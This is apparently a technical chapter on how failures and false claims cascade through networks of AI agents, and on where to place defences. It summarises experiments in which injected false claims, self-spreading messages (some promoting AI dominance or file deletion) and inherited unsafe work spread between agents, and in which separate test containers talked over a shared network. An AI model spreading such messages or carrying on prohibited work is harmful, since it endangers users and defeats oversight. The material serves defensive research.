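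Under simple contagion, repeated exposure weakens the effect of a safeguard. If an agent reads the same false claim ten times, with a 20% chance of accepting it each time, it has an 89% chance of eventually accepting it. Cutting the chance per reading to 16% lowers that only to 83%. An R of 1.2 would then fall only to about 1.11, so a safeguard that passed a test with single exposures could still leave the system above the threshold.

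Suppose instead that an agent adopts the claim only after receiving it from two separate sources, and that it has only two. A filter that removes one message in five, acting on each independently, lets both through 64% of the time, so adoption falls by 36%.

In his threshold model, where the share of switched neighbours decides whether a member switches, Watts looked at the members that a single neighbour is enough to tip, which he called vulnerable. With a threshold of 0.19, these are the members with at most five neighbours, since one in five is 20%. A large cascade can start from a small seed only if vulnerable members are connected to each other across the network. The condition for this is

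Σ *k*(*k* − 1)*vₖpₖ* / *c* > 1,

where *pₖ* is the share of members with *k* neighbours, *vₖ* is the chance that such a member is vulnerable, and *c* is the average number of neighbours. The factor *k* is there because a member with more neighbours is more likely to be next to one that has switched, and *k* − 1 counts the other neighbours it can then influence. The left-hand side is a reproduction number that counts only spread among vulnerable members.

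In a random network where members have four neighbours on average and a threshold of 0.19, this number is 1.73. If the threshold rises to 0.21, members with five neighbours are no longer vulnerable, and the number falls to 0.95. Raising the threshold by about a tenth therefore brings the number below 1, whereas a 20% cut in simple contagion from the same starting value would leave it above 1. But raising the threshold from 0.17 to 0.19, a change of the same size, has no effect because the same members remain vulnerable.

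The jump is this abrupt only because every member has the same threshold. Real agents would have different thresholds, and Watts found that this variation makes large cascades possible in a wider range of networks. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) adds that the effect of the variation depends on whether the members with low thresholds have many connections or few.

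Large cascades in Watts's model also require the average number of connections per agent to fall within a certain range. Near the lower edge of this range, cascades come in all sizes. Near the upper edge, almost every cascade is tiny, but a rare few spread to nearly the whole network. A safeguard that moves a system towards the upper edge therefore makes large cascades rarer but not smaller, until they stop altogether.

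The edges are exact only for infinite networks. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) reports large cascades in simulations well inside the region where Watts's condition rules them out. In a finite network, a cascade can jump from one cluster of vulnerable members to another, which the condition does not account for. If a weak safeguard moves a system just past the upper edge, the system may therefore still have an occasional large cascade. Testing is unlikely to reveal this. Close to the edge, Watts saw one large cascade in 1,000 trials, and the shock that started it was no different from the other 999.

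## What weak and strong defences did in experiments with groups of AI agents

Xie and colleagues tested six software frameworks that developers use to organise language-model agents into teams. In five of them, a false claim given to one agent spread to every agent in the team. Each team had three or four agents, in roles such as planner, programmer and reviewer. In LangChain and MetaGPT, each agent passes its work to the next. In CrewAI and LangGraph, a manager hands out the work and collects it. In AutoGen and CAMEL, all the agents share one conversation.

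The researchers put the claim, a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, in the first agent's standing instructions. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its output repeated or relied on it, and ignored mentions that rejected it. LangChain was the one exception, with 89% of its agents having adopted the claim by the end. Having a reviewer on the team did not reliably stop the claim from spreading.

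This test made adoption likely, because agents tend to give standing instructions more weight than a colleague's message. In a second experiment, the researchers sent a false claim as an ordinary message and counted how often it corrupted the team's final result. When they stated the claim bluntly, it corrupted the result in at most 12% of runs for every combination of framework and task except one, which reached 47%. When they presented it as company policy or an urgent security matter, it corrupted the result in 77–100% of runs in five of the frameworks.

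In the sixth framework, CrewAI, these disguised claims succeeded only 32–52% of the time. They succeeded 98–100% of the time in LangGraph, which also routes work through a manager. A team's layout is therefore a poor guide to its per-step risk, and rewording a claim can raise that risk by far more than a weak intervention lowers it.

### Slowing a claim that agents rarely drop

Agents in a team read each other's output every round, so an agent that rejects a false claim once may accept it later. If no agent ever drops the claim after accepting it, a safeguard that only makes acceptance less likely will slow the spread without stopping it. Xie and colleagues' data come close to this case. The fitted recovery rate, at which agents drop what they had accepted, was at most 2.5% per round in a test with a meaningless codeword and in the logs of the disguised attacks. It was 8% and 10% in two other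 undefended groups.

To illustrate, take six agents who all read each other, one of whom holds a false claim from the start. Let the transmission probability be 37%, the value Xie and colleagues fitted to five such agents in the codeword test, and let the recovery rate be zero. If *s* is the chance that each of the other five agents holds the claim after round *t*, their model gives

*s*ₜ₊₁ = 1 − (1 − *s*ₜ)(1 − *β*)(1 − *βs*ₜ)⁴,

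where *β* is the transmission probability. The three factors in brackets are the chance that the agent did not hold the claim already, the chance that it does not pick it up from the first agent, and the chance that it does not pick it up from any of the other four.

| Round | No safeguard | Transmission cut by 20% | Transmission cut by 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 30% | 7% |
| 2 | 78% | 66% | 16% |
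| 3 | 96% | 90% | 26% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 98% | 37% |
| 5 | 99.96% | 99.6% | 47% |

The 20% cut delays the claim's spread by less than one round. The 80% cut keeps the claim from reaching most of the agents for five rounds, which may be long enough for the team to finish its task, but the share of agents it has reached is still rising.

The weak intervention would not be enough with a recovery rate of 10% either. At that rate, transmission in the AutoGen group would have to fall by about 87% before agents dropped the claim as fast as they picked it up.

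Delay is useful if someone corrects the claim in the meantime. Xie and colleagues intervened at different steps of one workflow and counted the rounds of contaminated output that had built up by then. The average was 1.0 at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. These figures show how much work would need checking, but not whether a late correction succeeds less often.

### Self-checks and screening

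Xie and colleagues then compared several defences on MetaGPT, AutoGen and LangGraph. The simplest was self-reflection, in which each agent reviews and revises its own message before sending it. Another, AGrail, checks each message for safety and replaces those that fail the check with a placeholder. A third limits which agents can act after a given agent.

The researchers' own defence is a program that sits between the agents and splits every message into single claims. It compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed, and lets through those that follow from the record. If a claim contradicts the record, the program returns it to the sender with the evidence and asks for the message to be rewritten, a step the researchers call rollback.

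Many claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. In the light mode, the program marks such claims as uncertain and forwards them. In the strict mode, it uses a language model to check all of them against a knowledge base. In the balanced mode, it checks only those from the most influential agents.

The next table gives averages over the three frameworks. A clean result is one that the false claim did not corrupt. The first row comes from the separate runs in which the researchers attacked the same frameworks with no defence in place.

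| Defence | Clean results, blunt claim | Clean results, disguised claim | Clean and usable, all attacks | Tokens per clean and usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2% | – | – |
| Self-reflection | 85% | 6% | 32% | 12,700 |
| AGrail | 98% | 69% | 11% | 19,900 |
| Restricted order of agents | 93% | 68% | 16% | 13,300 |
| Screening, light | 97% | 86% | 88% | 21,200 |
| Screening, balanced | 98% | 90% | 91% | 30,800 |
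| Screening, strict | 97% | 93% | 93% | 57,600 |

Across all attacks, self-reflection kept 32% of final results clean, while screening kept 89–94% clean. With no defence, about 32% stay clean under the same attacks because blunt claims mostly fail anyway, so self-reflection seems to have had no benefit on average. Against disguised claims, it lowered the share of corrupted results from about 98% to 94%. An agent that has already accepted a claim may have no reason to question it on a second reading.

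AGrail and the restricted order prevented many corrupted results, but mostly by stopping the team from producing anything usable. Both did far better than self-reflection if only corrupted results are counted, but self-reflection left more usable work. The researchers had to adapt both defences to this setting, so other versions might do better.

Screening was a strong intervention even in its light mode, which cut the share of results corrupted by disguised claims by about 85%. This may be because the light mode made transmission less likely. In fits to two of the groups, it lowered the transmission probability by just over 80%, from 42% to 7% in LangGraph and from 26% to 5% in AutoGen.

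Moving from the light to the strict mode lowered the share of corrupted results from 11% to 6% overall, but it used 2.7 times as many tokens and raised the average time from 150 to 218 seconds. The extra checking made no difference for security-themed claims in LangGraph, where all three modes kept 77% of results clean, so the remaining failures there probably had a cause that more verification does not address.

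### Detection without blocking

Xie and colleagues also removed one part of the strict defence at a time. With no defence, 2.2% of results were clean. When the program could still detect suspect claims but could not block them or send them back, 3.1% were clean, and the next agent still received and used the suspect claims. This version used almost five times as many tokens as no defence.

Blocking without detection gave 14.4%, and leaving out the step that splits messages into claims gave 40.0%. Results varied widely between runs, particularly when the splitting step was left out, so it is uncertain which of the two figures would be higher if the experiment were repeated.

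Like a misuse chain, this defence needs every part to work. A developer who installed detection first and tested it alone would see a gain of about one percentage point and might abandon it, even though detection contributes far more once blocking is in place.

Screening may work less well outside the laboratory. The researchers built the knowledge base themselves, and a company may have no reliable record against which to check a new claim. Their attackers sent one message and did not adapt to the defence. They also scored adoption as all or nothing, so an agent that became slightly less careful because of a false claim did not count. They left for future work both longer tasks and attackers with wider access.

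### A warning of one paragraph

A much simpler defence had a larger effect in another set of experiments. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied messages that persuade an agent to adopt an idea or carry out an action and then pass the message on. To find messages that spread, they had a language model rewrite candidates over many generations and kept the most successful.

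The experiments tested whether ideas spread through a team of six agents working on a shared coding project. One agent started with the idea in its standing instructions and could only send messages. At the end, the other agents learned that they were about to lose their working memory and could write notes for later. An agent counted as infected only if its notes clearly promoted the idea.

Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B took up an ideology of AI dominance, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. Harmless ideas, such as concern for whales, spread more easily.

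The second setting was a chain of brief meetings. An infected agent met a new one, each took ten turns, and both then lost the conversation and kept only their files. The new agent went on to meet others if it had saved the message in a form likely to make the agent pass it on. Here the researchers also developed messages containing requests for actions, ranging from saving an advertisement to deleting files.

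The agent that started a chain infected the next one in 61% of attempts, and later agents did so in about 50%. Of the later agents, 88% had saved the message in their standing instructions, and they succeeded 55% of the time. The rest had saved it in another file and succeeded 17% of the time.

At that rate, the message can keep spreading if each infected agent meets more than two others. A weak intervention that lowered the rate to 40% would raise that threshold only to two and a half. In a network where agents meet ten others, the message would still spread rapidly.

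The researchers then added one paragraph to the new agents' standing instructions. It warned that some agents carry ideas designed to spread themselves, and told the new agents not to comply with requests to do something and pass the request on. The researchers wrote the paragraph in a single attempt, and it stopped all the action messages from spreading.

The researchers next tried to develop messages that would get past the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 candidates, none had spread beyond the first new agent. The best candidate infected that agent about 5% of the time. Some warned agents persuaded the infected agent to remove the message from its instructions, so the warning helped infected agents recover as well as making other agents less likely to adopt the message.

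The attempt to defeat the warning used only one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a search that produced openly self-spreading messages. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that a message that can make a model ignore its instructions might defeat the warning, but they expect that defenders could then adjust it with little effort.

### The second hop

In the coding team, the messages spread much less when the first agent could reach only one colleague, who had to convince the rest. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this the two-hop bottleneck. The first agent had instructions written to make it persuasive, while its colleague had only the messages it had read.

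The bottleneck arose partly because the researchers had selected the messages in a team where the first agent could reach everyone. When they selected messages in the chain of meetings instead, infection rates dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. The successful messages told each agent to copy them word for word.

When agents did not copy a message exactly, its content could fade as it spread. In one chain, a message about AI rights became a vaguer invitation to treat other agents as real. A count of infected agents would therefore overstate how far the original idea had travelled. Some messages altered over chains of 20 hops also spread better than the originals, so the per-step risk may rise above the level measured at the start.

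On a simulated social network, none of the messages got past the first hop. New agents distrusted posts, and those that adopted a message mixed it with other topics in their own posts. On Gemini 3 Flash, a version that used a program to overwrite the agent's instructions passed from one agent to the next about 60% of the time, but the researchers did not test it over more hops. They also searched posts from Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and found about 2,000 apparent attempts to start such a spread, but no clear case of continued transmission from agent to agent.

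### Cost and strength

The warning is a strong intervention, even though it takes almost no resources to add. In the conditions tested, it lowered the chance of infection per meeting from about 50% to at most 5%, a cut of at least 90%. Ten successive 20% cuts would have about the same effect. Self-reflection adds a second pass over every message, yet it had almost no effect on disguised claims in Xie and colleagues' tests.

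A likely reason for the difference is that the warning describes what agents should look for. Every message that spread well in the chain contained an explicit request to pass it on, which ordinary work rarely includes. An outdated notice about a data source contains no such request, and agents spread it by doing their jobs. The warning would probably do little to stop it, though neither group of researchers tested this.

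For the screening program, Xie and colleagues used a small language model to decide whether a claim follows from the record. The model runs locally and needs no paid tokens. They compared it with GPT-4o-mini, a larger general-purpose model, on claims that people had labelled.

| Model | Correct overall | Unsupported claims wrongly passed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small local model | 71% | 2.3% | 0.15 seconds |
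| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 20.5% | 0.68 seconds |

The small model made more mistakes overall, but it was much less likely to let an unsupported claim through, which is the dangerous mistake. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 52 claims, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Preventing agents from editing their own standing instructions might take similarly little effort. In the chain of meetings, agents that saved the message in another file infected others 17% of the time, compared with 55% for agents that saved it in their standing instructions, mostly because they never brought it up. Write-protecting the instructions might not achieve the same reduction, because the agents chose where to save the message, and those that chose another file may have differed in other ways.

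### Agents that inherit unsafe work

Wu and colleagues examined a single handover more closely with RogueHandoff-20, a benchmark of 20 tasks that an agent carries out in a test environment. Each task has a prohibited action that would cause harm. The researchers used a modified model to start an unsafe attempt at each task, then gave this to another agent as work in progress and told it to continue.

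A protected log recorded what the second agent did. An attempt counted as harmful only if that agent itself carried out a new prohibited action, so unsafe text and failed attempts did not count. The researchers tested four model configurations this way.

On normal versions of the tasks, the agents caused harm in 0–5% of cases. After inheriting the unsafe work, they caused harm in 40–95%. These rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers directly asked for the same harmful outcome. Training an agent to refuse harmful requests may therefore offer less protection when the harm appears to be part of a job already under way.

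If each agent that goes wrong hands its work to two others, and every agent that continues the unsafe work also passes it on, the reproduction number R would be between 0.8 and 1.9 for these configurations. A safeguard that made adoption 20% less likely would lower that range to between 0.64 and 1.52. This would bring R from above 1 to below 1 only for a configuration whose adoption rate had been between 50% and 62.5%.

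Wu and colleagues state that they have not demonstrated a cascade that starts and spreads on its own. They supplied the unsafe work themselves and presented it as the agent's own earlier activity. An agent might give less weight to a message from another agent.

The researchers examined 14 cases from public software for testing agents and found ways that supposedly separate runs could communicate. One program, mini-SWE-agent, starts each run in its own container, an isolated environment for software, but the containers share a network by default. The researchers used this network to send three test strings from one container to another.

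Turning off the receiving container's network blocked this route, and the program could still run commands locally. For a task that needs no network access, changing this one setting therefore closes the route completely, whereas a 20% cut in the chance that an agent accepts what it receives would leave it open.

### Chains in which errors shrink

Errors do not always grow as agents pass work along. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents that answered questions on ten topics, including photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into single claims, then used reference facts and a language-model judge to score each claim from 0 (fully supported) to 1 (unsupported).

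In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last. The chains' averages imply a score of about 0.35 for the second agent. Each handover therefore lowered the score by roughly a fifth, the size of the standard weak intervention, and the two handovers together lowered it by 36%.

The researchers followed individual claims from one agent to the next and found that the later agent corrected or weakened 55% of them and made 7% worse. Another 15% disappeared or changed when they should not have, so part of the apparent improvement came from agents saying less. This loss may also explain why factual accuracy, which the researchers measured separately, fell from 78.9% to 76.9% along the three-agent chains.

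The order of the models may also explain some of the fall in score along the chain. Each model's average exactly matches the average for one position, as it would if GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. If LLaMA-3 makes fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.3 on its own, the score would fall even if no agent corrected another. Revision probably has some effect, since a single model that revised its own answer scored 0.37, about 11% lower than the 0.42 for a single answer.

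The results probably differ from Xie and colleagues' because of what the receiving agent can check. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents had the original question and could compare earlier answers with what they had learned about well-known subjects in training. Scores were lowest for photosynthesis and DNA, and highest for black holes and the Roman Empire. An agent that reads that a company has moved its data has no such knowledge, so a second or third agent adds little protection unless it can look up the data source itself.

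## Where in the network a defence is placed and how many agents have it

In the experiments with agent teams, researchers usually gave a defence to every agent. Outside the laboratory, only some agents will have one, because different companies run them or because checking every message costs too much. The result then depends on how well the defence works and on its coverage, the share of agents that have it.

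Suppose a share *c* of agents check their messages before sending them, and the check stops a share *e* of the messages that would have made another agent fail. A failing agent without the check causes R further failures on average, and one with the check causes R(1 − *e*). The average over both kinds is

(1 − *c*)R + *c*R(1 − *e*) = R(1 − *ce*).

Large cascades stop once this falls below 1, which requires

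*ce* > 1 − 1/R.

With an R of 2, coverage times effectiveness (*ce*) has to exceed 50% to bring R below 1, so a check that stops 60% of harmful messages must cover more than 83% of agents. At 50% coverage, R falls only to 1.4, and a large cascade reaches 51% of agents instead of 80%.

| R | Coverage needed, 20% effective | 60% effective | 90% effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 45% | 15% | 10% |
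| 1.2 | 83% | 28% | 19% |
| 2 | Not possible | 83% | 56% |
| 3 | Not possible | Not possible | 74% |

In the table, "not possible" means that R stays above 1 even if every agent has the check. A weak intervention of the standard size needs high coverage unless R is already very close to 1.

### When each company decides for itself

In a hypothetical network, ten companies of equal size have agents that all exchange messages with each other. R is 2, and each company can buy the 60% check.

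| Companies with the check | R | Share of agents a large cascade reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 80% |
| 1 | 1.88 | 76% |
| 5 | 1.40 | 51% |
| 7 | 1.16 | 26% |
| 8 | 1.04 | 8% |
| 9 | 0.92 | No large cascades |

A check on outgoing messages protects other companies' agents as much as the buyer's own. The first company to adopt it pays the whole cost and gets a tenth of a small benefit, so each company has reason to wait for the others. This is the free-riding problem that Varian studied.

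A check on incoming messages gives the company that owns it more protection, although stopping large cascades takes the same coverage. If five companies have the check, a large cascade reaches 30% of their agents and 59% of everyone else's, and this 29-point gap is a good reason to buy it. Once eight companies have it, the gap shrinks to 7 points (5% against 12%) because less risk remains. The ninth company therefore has the least to gain for itself, even though its decision to buy would end large cascades for all ten.

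A company depends less on other companies if most of its agents' contacts are internal. If 80% are internal, each failure causes 1.6 more inside the company, and the company's own check lowers that to 0.64. Errors still arrive from outside, but they can no longer keep spreading within the company.

### Why averages mislead in uneven networks

The coverage rule treats all agents as equally likely to spread a failure. In many networks a few hubs have far more connections than the rest, and this raises R in two ways. A hub is more likely to receive a failure, because more agents can pass one to it, and it then has more agents to pass the failure to. If failures have a lasting effect and connections are otherwise random,

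R = *p* × (⟨*k*²⟩ − ⟨*k*⟩) / ⟨*k*⟩,

where *p* is the chance that a failure crosses a given connection, *k* is an agent's number of connections, and the angle brackets mean an average over all agents. Squaring *k* gives the hubs a large weight.

In a large network where 99% of agents have 4 connections and 1% are hubs with 104, the average is 5. If *p* is 5%, R is 1.19. If every agent had exactly 5 connections, R would be 0.2 at the same *p*, and cascades would die out almost at once. The next table shows what different defences would do in the network with hubs if they acted on the messages an agent receives.

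| Defence | Agents covered | R |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.19 |
| 20% effective, every agent | 100% | 0.95 |
| 20% effective, everyone except the hubs | 99% | 1.17 |
| 20% effective, hubs only | 1% | 0.98 |
| Perfect protection, agents chosen at random | 1% | 1.18 |
| Perfect protection, hubs only | 1% | 0.12 |

In this network, a weak intervention on the hubs, which are 1% of the agents, brings R below 1, while the same intervention on the other 99% barely changes it. The coverage rule still works if *c* means the share of the spread that passes through protected agents, which is 90% when the hubs are protected.

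### Networks without a threshold

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's *Immunization of complex networks* examines scale-free networks, an extreme case in which the share of members with *k* connections falls as a power of *k*. The biggest hubs get larger as the network grows. In many of these networks, ⟨*k*²⟩, the average of *k*², also grows without limit, although the average number of connections stays the same.

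In their model, members can fail again after they recover. The spreading rate is the rate at which a failure crosses one connection, divided by the recovery rate. Failures persist if this rate exceeds ⟨*k*⟩/⟨*k*²⟩, a threshold that shrinks towards zero as the network grows. So in a very large network, a uniform cut in the spreading rate cannot end the spread, whether the cut is 20% or 90%. Protecting randomly chosen members cannot end it either, unless every member is protected.

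The two physicists tested this in simulations with a spreading rate of 0.25 on networks of 10,000 to 1 million members, who had six connections on average. In a fairly even network, failures died out once about 38.5% of members had full protection, and protecting the best-connected members first made no difference. In a scale-free network, protecting members at random had no such threshold, but protecting the best-connected first stopped failures at about 16%. Their approximate formula gives about 7% for the same settings, so it seems to overstate the advantage of targeting, which is still large in the simulations.

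They also used a map of the Internet with 6,313 nodes. Protecting a random quarter of the nodes reduced the share infected by less than half, whereas protecting a very small number of the best-connected ones was enough to stop the infection from persisting. They concluded that only a global organisation securing selected routers or domains could protect the Internet well, and that it was hard to see how such an organisation would operate. The companies in the earlier example would face a similar difficulty if one of them ran the hub, because that company's decision would matter more than all the others' combined.

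Real networks are finite, so the threshold stays above zero. In *Epidemic dynamics in finite size scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated how low it gets. For the type of scale-free network they simulated, their formula gives a threshold of 0.072 with 10,000 members, compared with 0.167 for an even network. At a spreading rate of 0.25, random protection would then have to cover 71% of members, or 81% in a network of a million, which is demanding but not impossible. In networks with still larger hubs, the threshold at 10,000 members is close to a tenth of that in an even network with the same average number of connections.

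A later correction found that networks need not be scale-free for this to happen. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2010) showed that if members can fail repeatedly and the connections are fixed, a single hub with *k* connections can keep a failure going once the spreading rate exceeds 1/√*k*. The hub infects its neighbours, recovers, and catches the failure from them again. *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* (Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2013) reached a similar conclusion for a wide class of random networks. But if each member can fail only once, the threshold for spreading vanishes only in scale-free networks.

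For a hub with 100 connections, the critical spreading rate is 0.1. Cutting the spreading rate by 20% gives some protection, but that protection is lost if the hub grows to 156 connections. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras consider the result of limited use for human epidemics because people's contacts change quickly. It may apply better to AI agents, because developers often fix which agents read each other's output, and an agent's session can fail again after a reset.

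### Finding hubs without a map

Targeting requires knowing which members are the hubs. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* notes that targeting is effective because it uses this information, but hard to carry out since defenders usually know only part of the network. No single company can see every connection between its agents and those of other companies.

In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed a way around this. The defender picks members at random, asks each to name one random contact, and protects the contact instead of the member. Hubs appear on many contact lists, so this method finds them far more often than picking members at random does. In the network where each agent has either 4 or 104 connections, 1% of agents are hubs, but a random contact is a hub about 21% of the time.

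In the scale-free networks studied, protecting contacts named by other members cut the share of members that needed protection from nearly 100% to about 25%. Protecting only contacts named by at least two members lowered it further. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) reports another method that uses only local information and works practically as well as targeting with a full map of the network.

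An operator could apply the idea to AI agents by picking agents at random, using message logs to find one source that each has recently read, and putting the check on that source. This would miss a hub that had just become popular, so the operator would have to repeat the sampling.

### Hubs in teams of agents

Xie and colleagues planted an error in either the manager or a worker in LangGraph and CrewAI, the two frameworks that route work through a manager. An error planted in the manager reached every agent in both frameworks. When they planted it in a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI, because the error could reach the other workers only if the manager accepted it first.

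The manager was therefore already filtering out most of the other agents' errors. A check on the messages workers send to it would improve that filtering but would miss errors that start with the manager. A check on what the manager sends out covers both kinds of error.

Their screening program can also check either hubs (the balanced mode) or every agent (the strict mode). On average, the two modes kept about the same number of results clean, but the results differ widely between frameworks. The framework results given here are for false claims that the attacker presented as company policy.

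| Framework | Light: clean results, tokens | Balanced | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (chain) | 85%, 16,000 | 88%, 23,200 | 95%, 49,600 |
| AutoGen (shared conversation) | 97%, 30,000 | 95%, 30,100 | 100%, 77,800 |
| LangGraph (manager) | 58%, 14,400 | 86%, 38,300 | 85%, 37,900 |

In LangGraph, verifying the hub's claims worked as well as the strict mode but saved no tokens, presumably because most claims pass through the manager. In AutoGen, the balanced mode used no more tokens than the light mode and worked no better, probably because the program found few influential agents to check. Targeting hubs helps most in networks that have them, but in a small team it may mean checking nearly everything.

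Transmission can also be uneven in larger groups. In a simulation of assistants sharing files, *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found an early R of 1.3 to 2.1. The most prolific fifth of affected agents caused 69% of transmissions, while 53% of affected agents caused none. Cutting every agent's transmission by 20% would lower R to between 1.04 and 1.68, which is still above 1. Blocking all transmission from the most prolific fifth would lower it to between 0.4 and 0.65.

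A defender could not rely on the second result, because some agents spread more failures than others by chance. Even if all agents were equally likely to pass a failure on, the fifth that spread the most would cause about half of the transmissions. Protecting agents in advance helps only to the extent that something observable, such as how many other agents read their files, predicts which ones will spread the most.

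### Attackers who choose their position

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) studied how network position affects an attack on much larger populations. Pairs of agents play a game in which they try to pick the same one of two words, using only their memory of recent rounds. To simulate thousands of agents with less computation, the researchers replaced live models with tables recording how four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, choose in each situation.

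Once 10,000 agents had settled on one of two words, the researchers replaced some of them with agents that always chose the other word. They then measured how many replacements it took to make the whole population switch at least half the time.

| Position of the planted agents | Median share needed, very uneven network | Median share needed, nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best-connected positions | 3% | 6% |
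| Random positions | 16% | 13% |
| Least-connected positions | 35% | 15% |

If a safeguard removed one in five planted agents, the attacker would have to plant 25% more. If it instead kept planted agents out of the best-connected positions, leaving them in random ones, the attacker would need about six times as many in the very uneven network.

Tests in which every agent can meet every other may also make a population look safer than it is. With Microsoft's Phi-4, it took 29% of agents to overturn the more popular word in such a population, but only 13% when each agent had four fixed neighbours. Most of the models followed this pattern, but with Llama the popular word was harder to overturn when agents had fixed neighbours.

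The study tested where to attack, so the benefit of guarding hubs is an inference. Its agents also chose between two words, which is much simpler than deciding whether to trust a colleague's report. But they changed their choice only after repeated exposure, so hubs seem to matter when spread requires repeated exposure as well as when one contact is enough.

### Placing a check early

A defender also chooses when in a cascade to place a check. Suppose R is 2 and a check ends the cascade three steps after the seed, after 15 failures on average. Moving the check one step earlier reduces the average to 7, while cutting R by 20% reduces it to about 9. If the check comes six steps after the seed, the average is 127 failures. Moving it one step earlier reduces that to 63, while the 20% cut in R reduces it to about 43. An earlier check therefore helps more in short tasks, and reducing spread helps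 more in long ones.

In Xie and colleagues' workflow, correcting the error at step 2 instead of step 6 avoided about three-quarters of the contaminated rounds. The agent in the architect's role received the correction both times, so a difference between roles does not explain the gap. Some of the gap arises simply because the later correction gives the error four more steps to contaminate the work. Each step of delay added about 0.7 of a contaminated round. This growth showed no sign of accelerating as it does in the branching example, probably because a small team soon runs out of unaffected agents.

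### What guarding a hub costs

Checks at a hub can delay everyone who depends on it. If a manager handles 200 messages one at a time and each check takes three seconds, the checks add ten minutes to the task. If ten workers split the same checks evenly and ran them in parallel, the checks would add only one minute. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the strict mode took longer than the light mode per clean and usable result. The balanced mode averaged 180 seconds, which avoided a little over half of that extra time.

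A guarded hub can also become a single point of failure. Suppose a manager sends a false claim to ten workers, who would all accept it. A filter that stops 20% of false claims could check the manager's message once before it goes out, or each worker could have its own filter. The figures in the table hold if the workers' filters fail independently.

| Outcome | One filter at the manager | A filter at each worker |
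|---|---|---|
| Average number of workers affected | 8 | 8 |
| Chance that no worker is affected | 20% | Almost zero |
| Chance that all ten are affected | 80% | 11% |

Both placements leave the same number of workers affected on average, so the better one depends on which outcome matters. If one affected worker is enough to ruin the result, the filter should go at the manager. Separate filters for each worker are much safer if the work can tolerate some affected workers but not all ten. Those filters need to differ, because ten copies of the same one would probably miss the same claim.

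## Cascades through overload and shared dependencies

In an overload cascade, a failure spreads because the parts still running have to take over the failed part's load, without any agent copying another's mistake.

Suppose five servers share 500 requests a second equally, and each can handle 120. If one stops, the other four would need to handle 125 each, so they would fail too. Making each server 20% less likely to stop on its own would prevent some of these first failures, so collapses would be rarer, but each one would still take down all five servers. Turning away 4% of the requests after the first failure would prevent the collapse, because four servers can handle the remaining 480. If the operator waits until a second server has failed, the share to turn away rises to 28%.

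A group of *n* equal parts can survive the loss of one if each has spare capacity of at least 1/(*n* − 1) of its load, which is 25% for five servers and 100% for two.

### How one failure overloads a network

Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, applied this idea to networks whose parts carry very different loads. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them. A node's load *L* is the number of shortest paths that run through it, and its capacity is

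*C* = (1 + *α*)*L*,

where *α* is the node's spare capacity as a share of its normal load. The researchers remove one node, and the traffic that used to pass through it takes other paths. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails for good. Its traffic moves in turn, and the process repeats until no remaining node is overloaded. The damage is the fall in the size of the largest group of nodes that are still connected.

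The table shows what happened when they removed a node with one of the heaviest loads.

| Network | Spare capacity | Loss from the largest connected group |
|---|---|---|
| Even, 5,000 nodes with 3 links each | 5% | No cascade |
| Scale-free, 5,000 nodes, about 3 links on average | 5% | More than 90% |
| Scale-free, about 5,000 nodes, 2 links on average | 20% | More than 60% |
| The same | 100% | More than 20% |
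| Map of the Internet, 6,474 nodes | Up to 40% | More than 20% |
| Power grid of the western US, 4,941 nodes | 100% | More than half |

Removing a random node rarely caused a large cascade, because most nodes carry little traffic. When a busy node failed, spare capacity of 20%, or even 100%, was often too little, because each node's capacity depends on its own normal load. For example, a node that normally carries 10 units of traffic and has 100% spare capacity can carry 20, so it overloads if a busy node fails and 50 units of that node's traffic move to it.

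In the power grid, removing the most heavily loaded nodes set off a large cascade, but removing the best-connected ones did not. An operator who chooses which nodes to protect by counting connections could therefore choose the wrong ones. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) used a version of the model in which links fail instead of nodes, and found that a cascade can jump to distant parts of the network, so watching only the neighbours of a failed part is not enough.

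### Overloads that outlast their cause

In Motter and Lai's model, failed nodes never recover. Engineers can restart a failed computer service, but an overload may continue after its cause has gone. Bronson and colleagues call this a metastable failure in *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (2021). A trigger, such as a burst of traffic, pushes the service over its limit, and a feedback loop keeps it there. Brooker (2021) quotes their argument that the loop is the root cause, because many different triggers can lead to the same failure.

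Retries are a common cause of such loops. Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. Clients who get no answer within a few seconds try again, up to two more times. If a burst pushes the load above 1,000, a queue builds up until every answer arrives after the client has stopped waiting for it. Each of the 800 new requests a second then leads to three attempts, so the service receives 2,400 a second and stays overloaded after the burst ends.

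With *D* new requests a second, up to *m* attempts at each and a capacity of *C*, the service can either work normally or stay overloaded if

*D* < *C* < *mD*.

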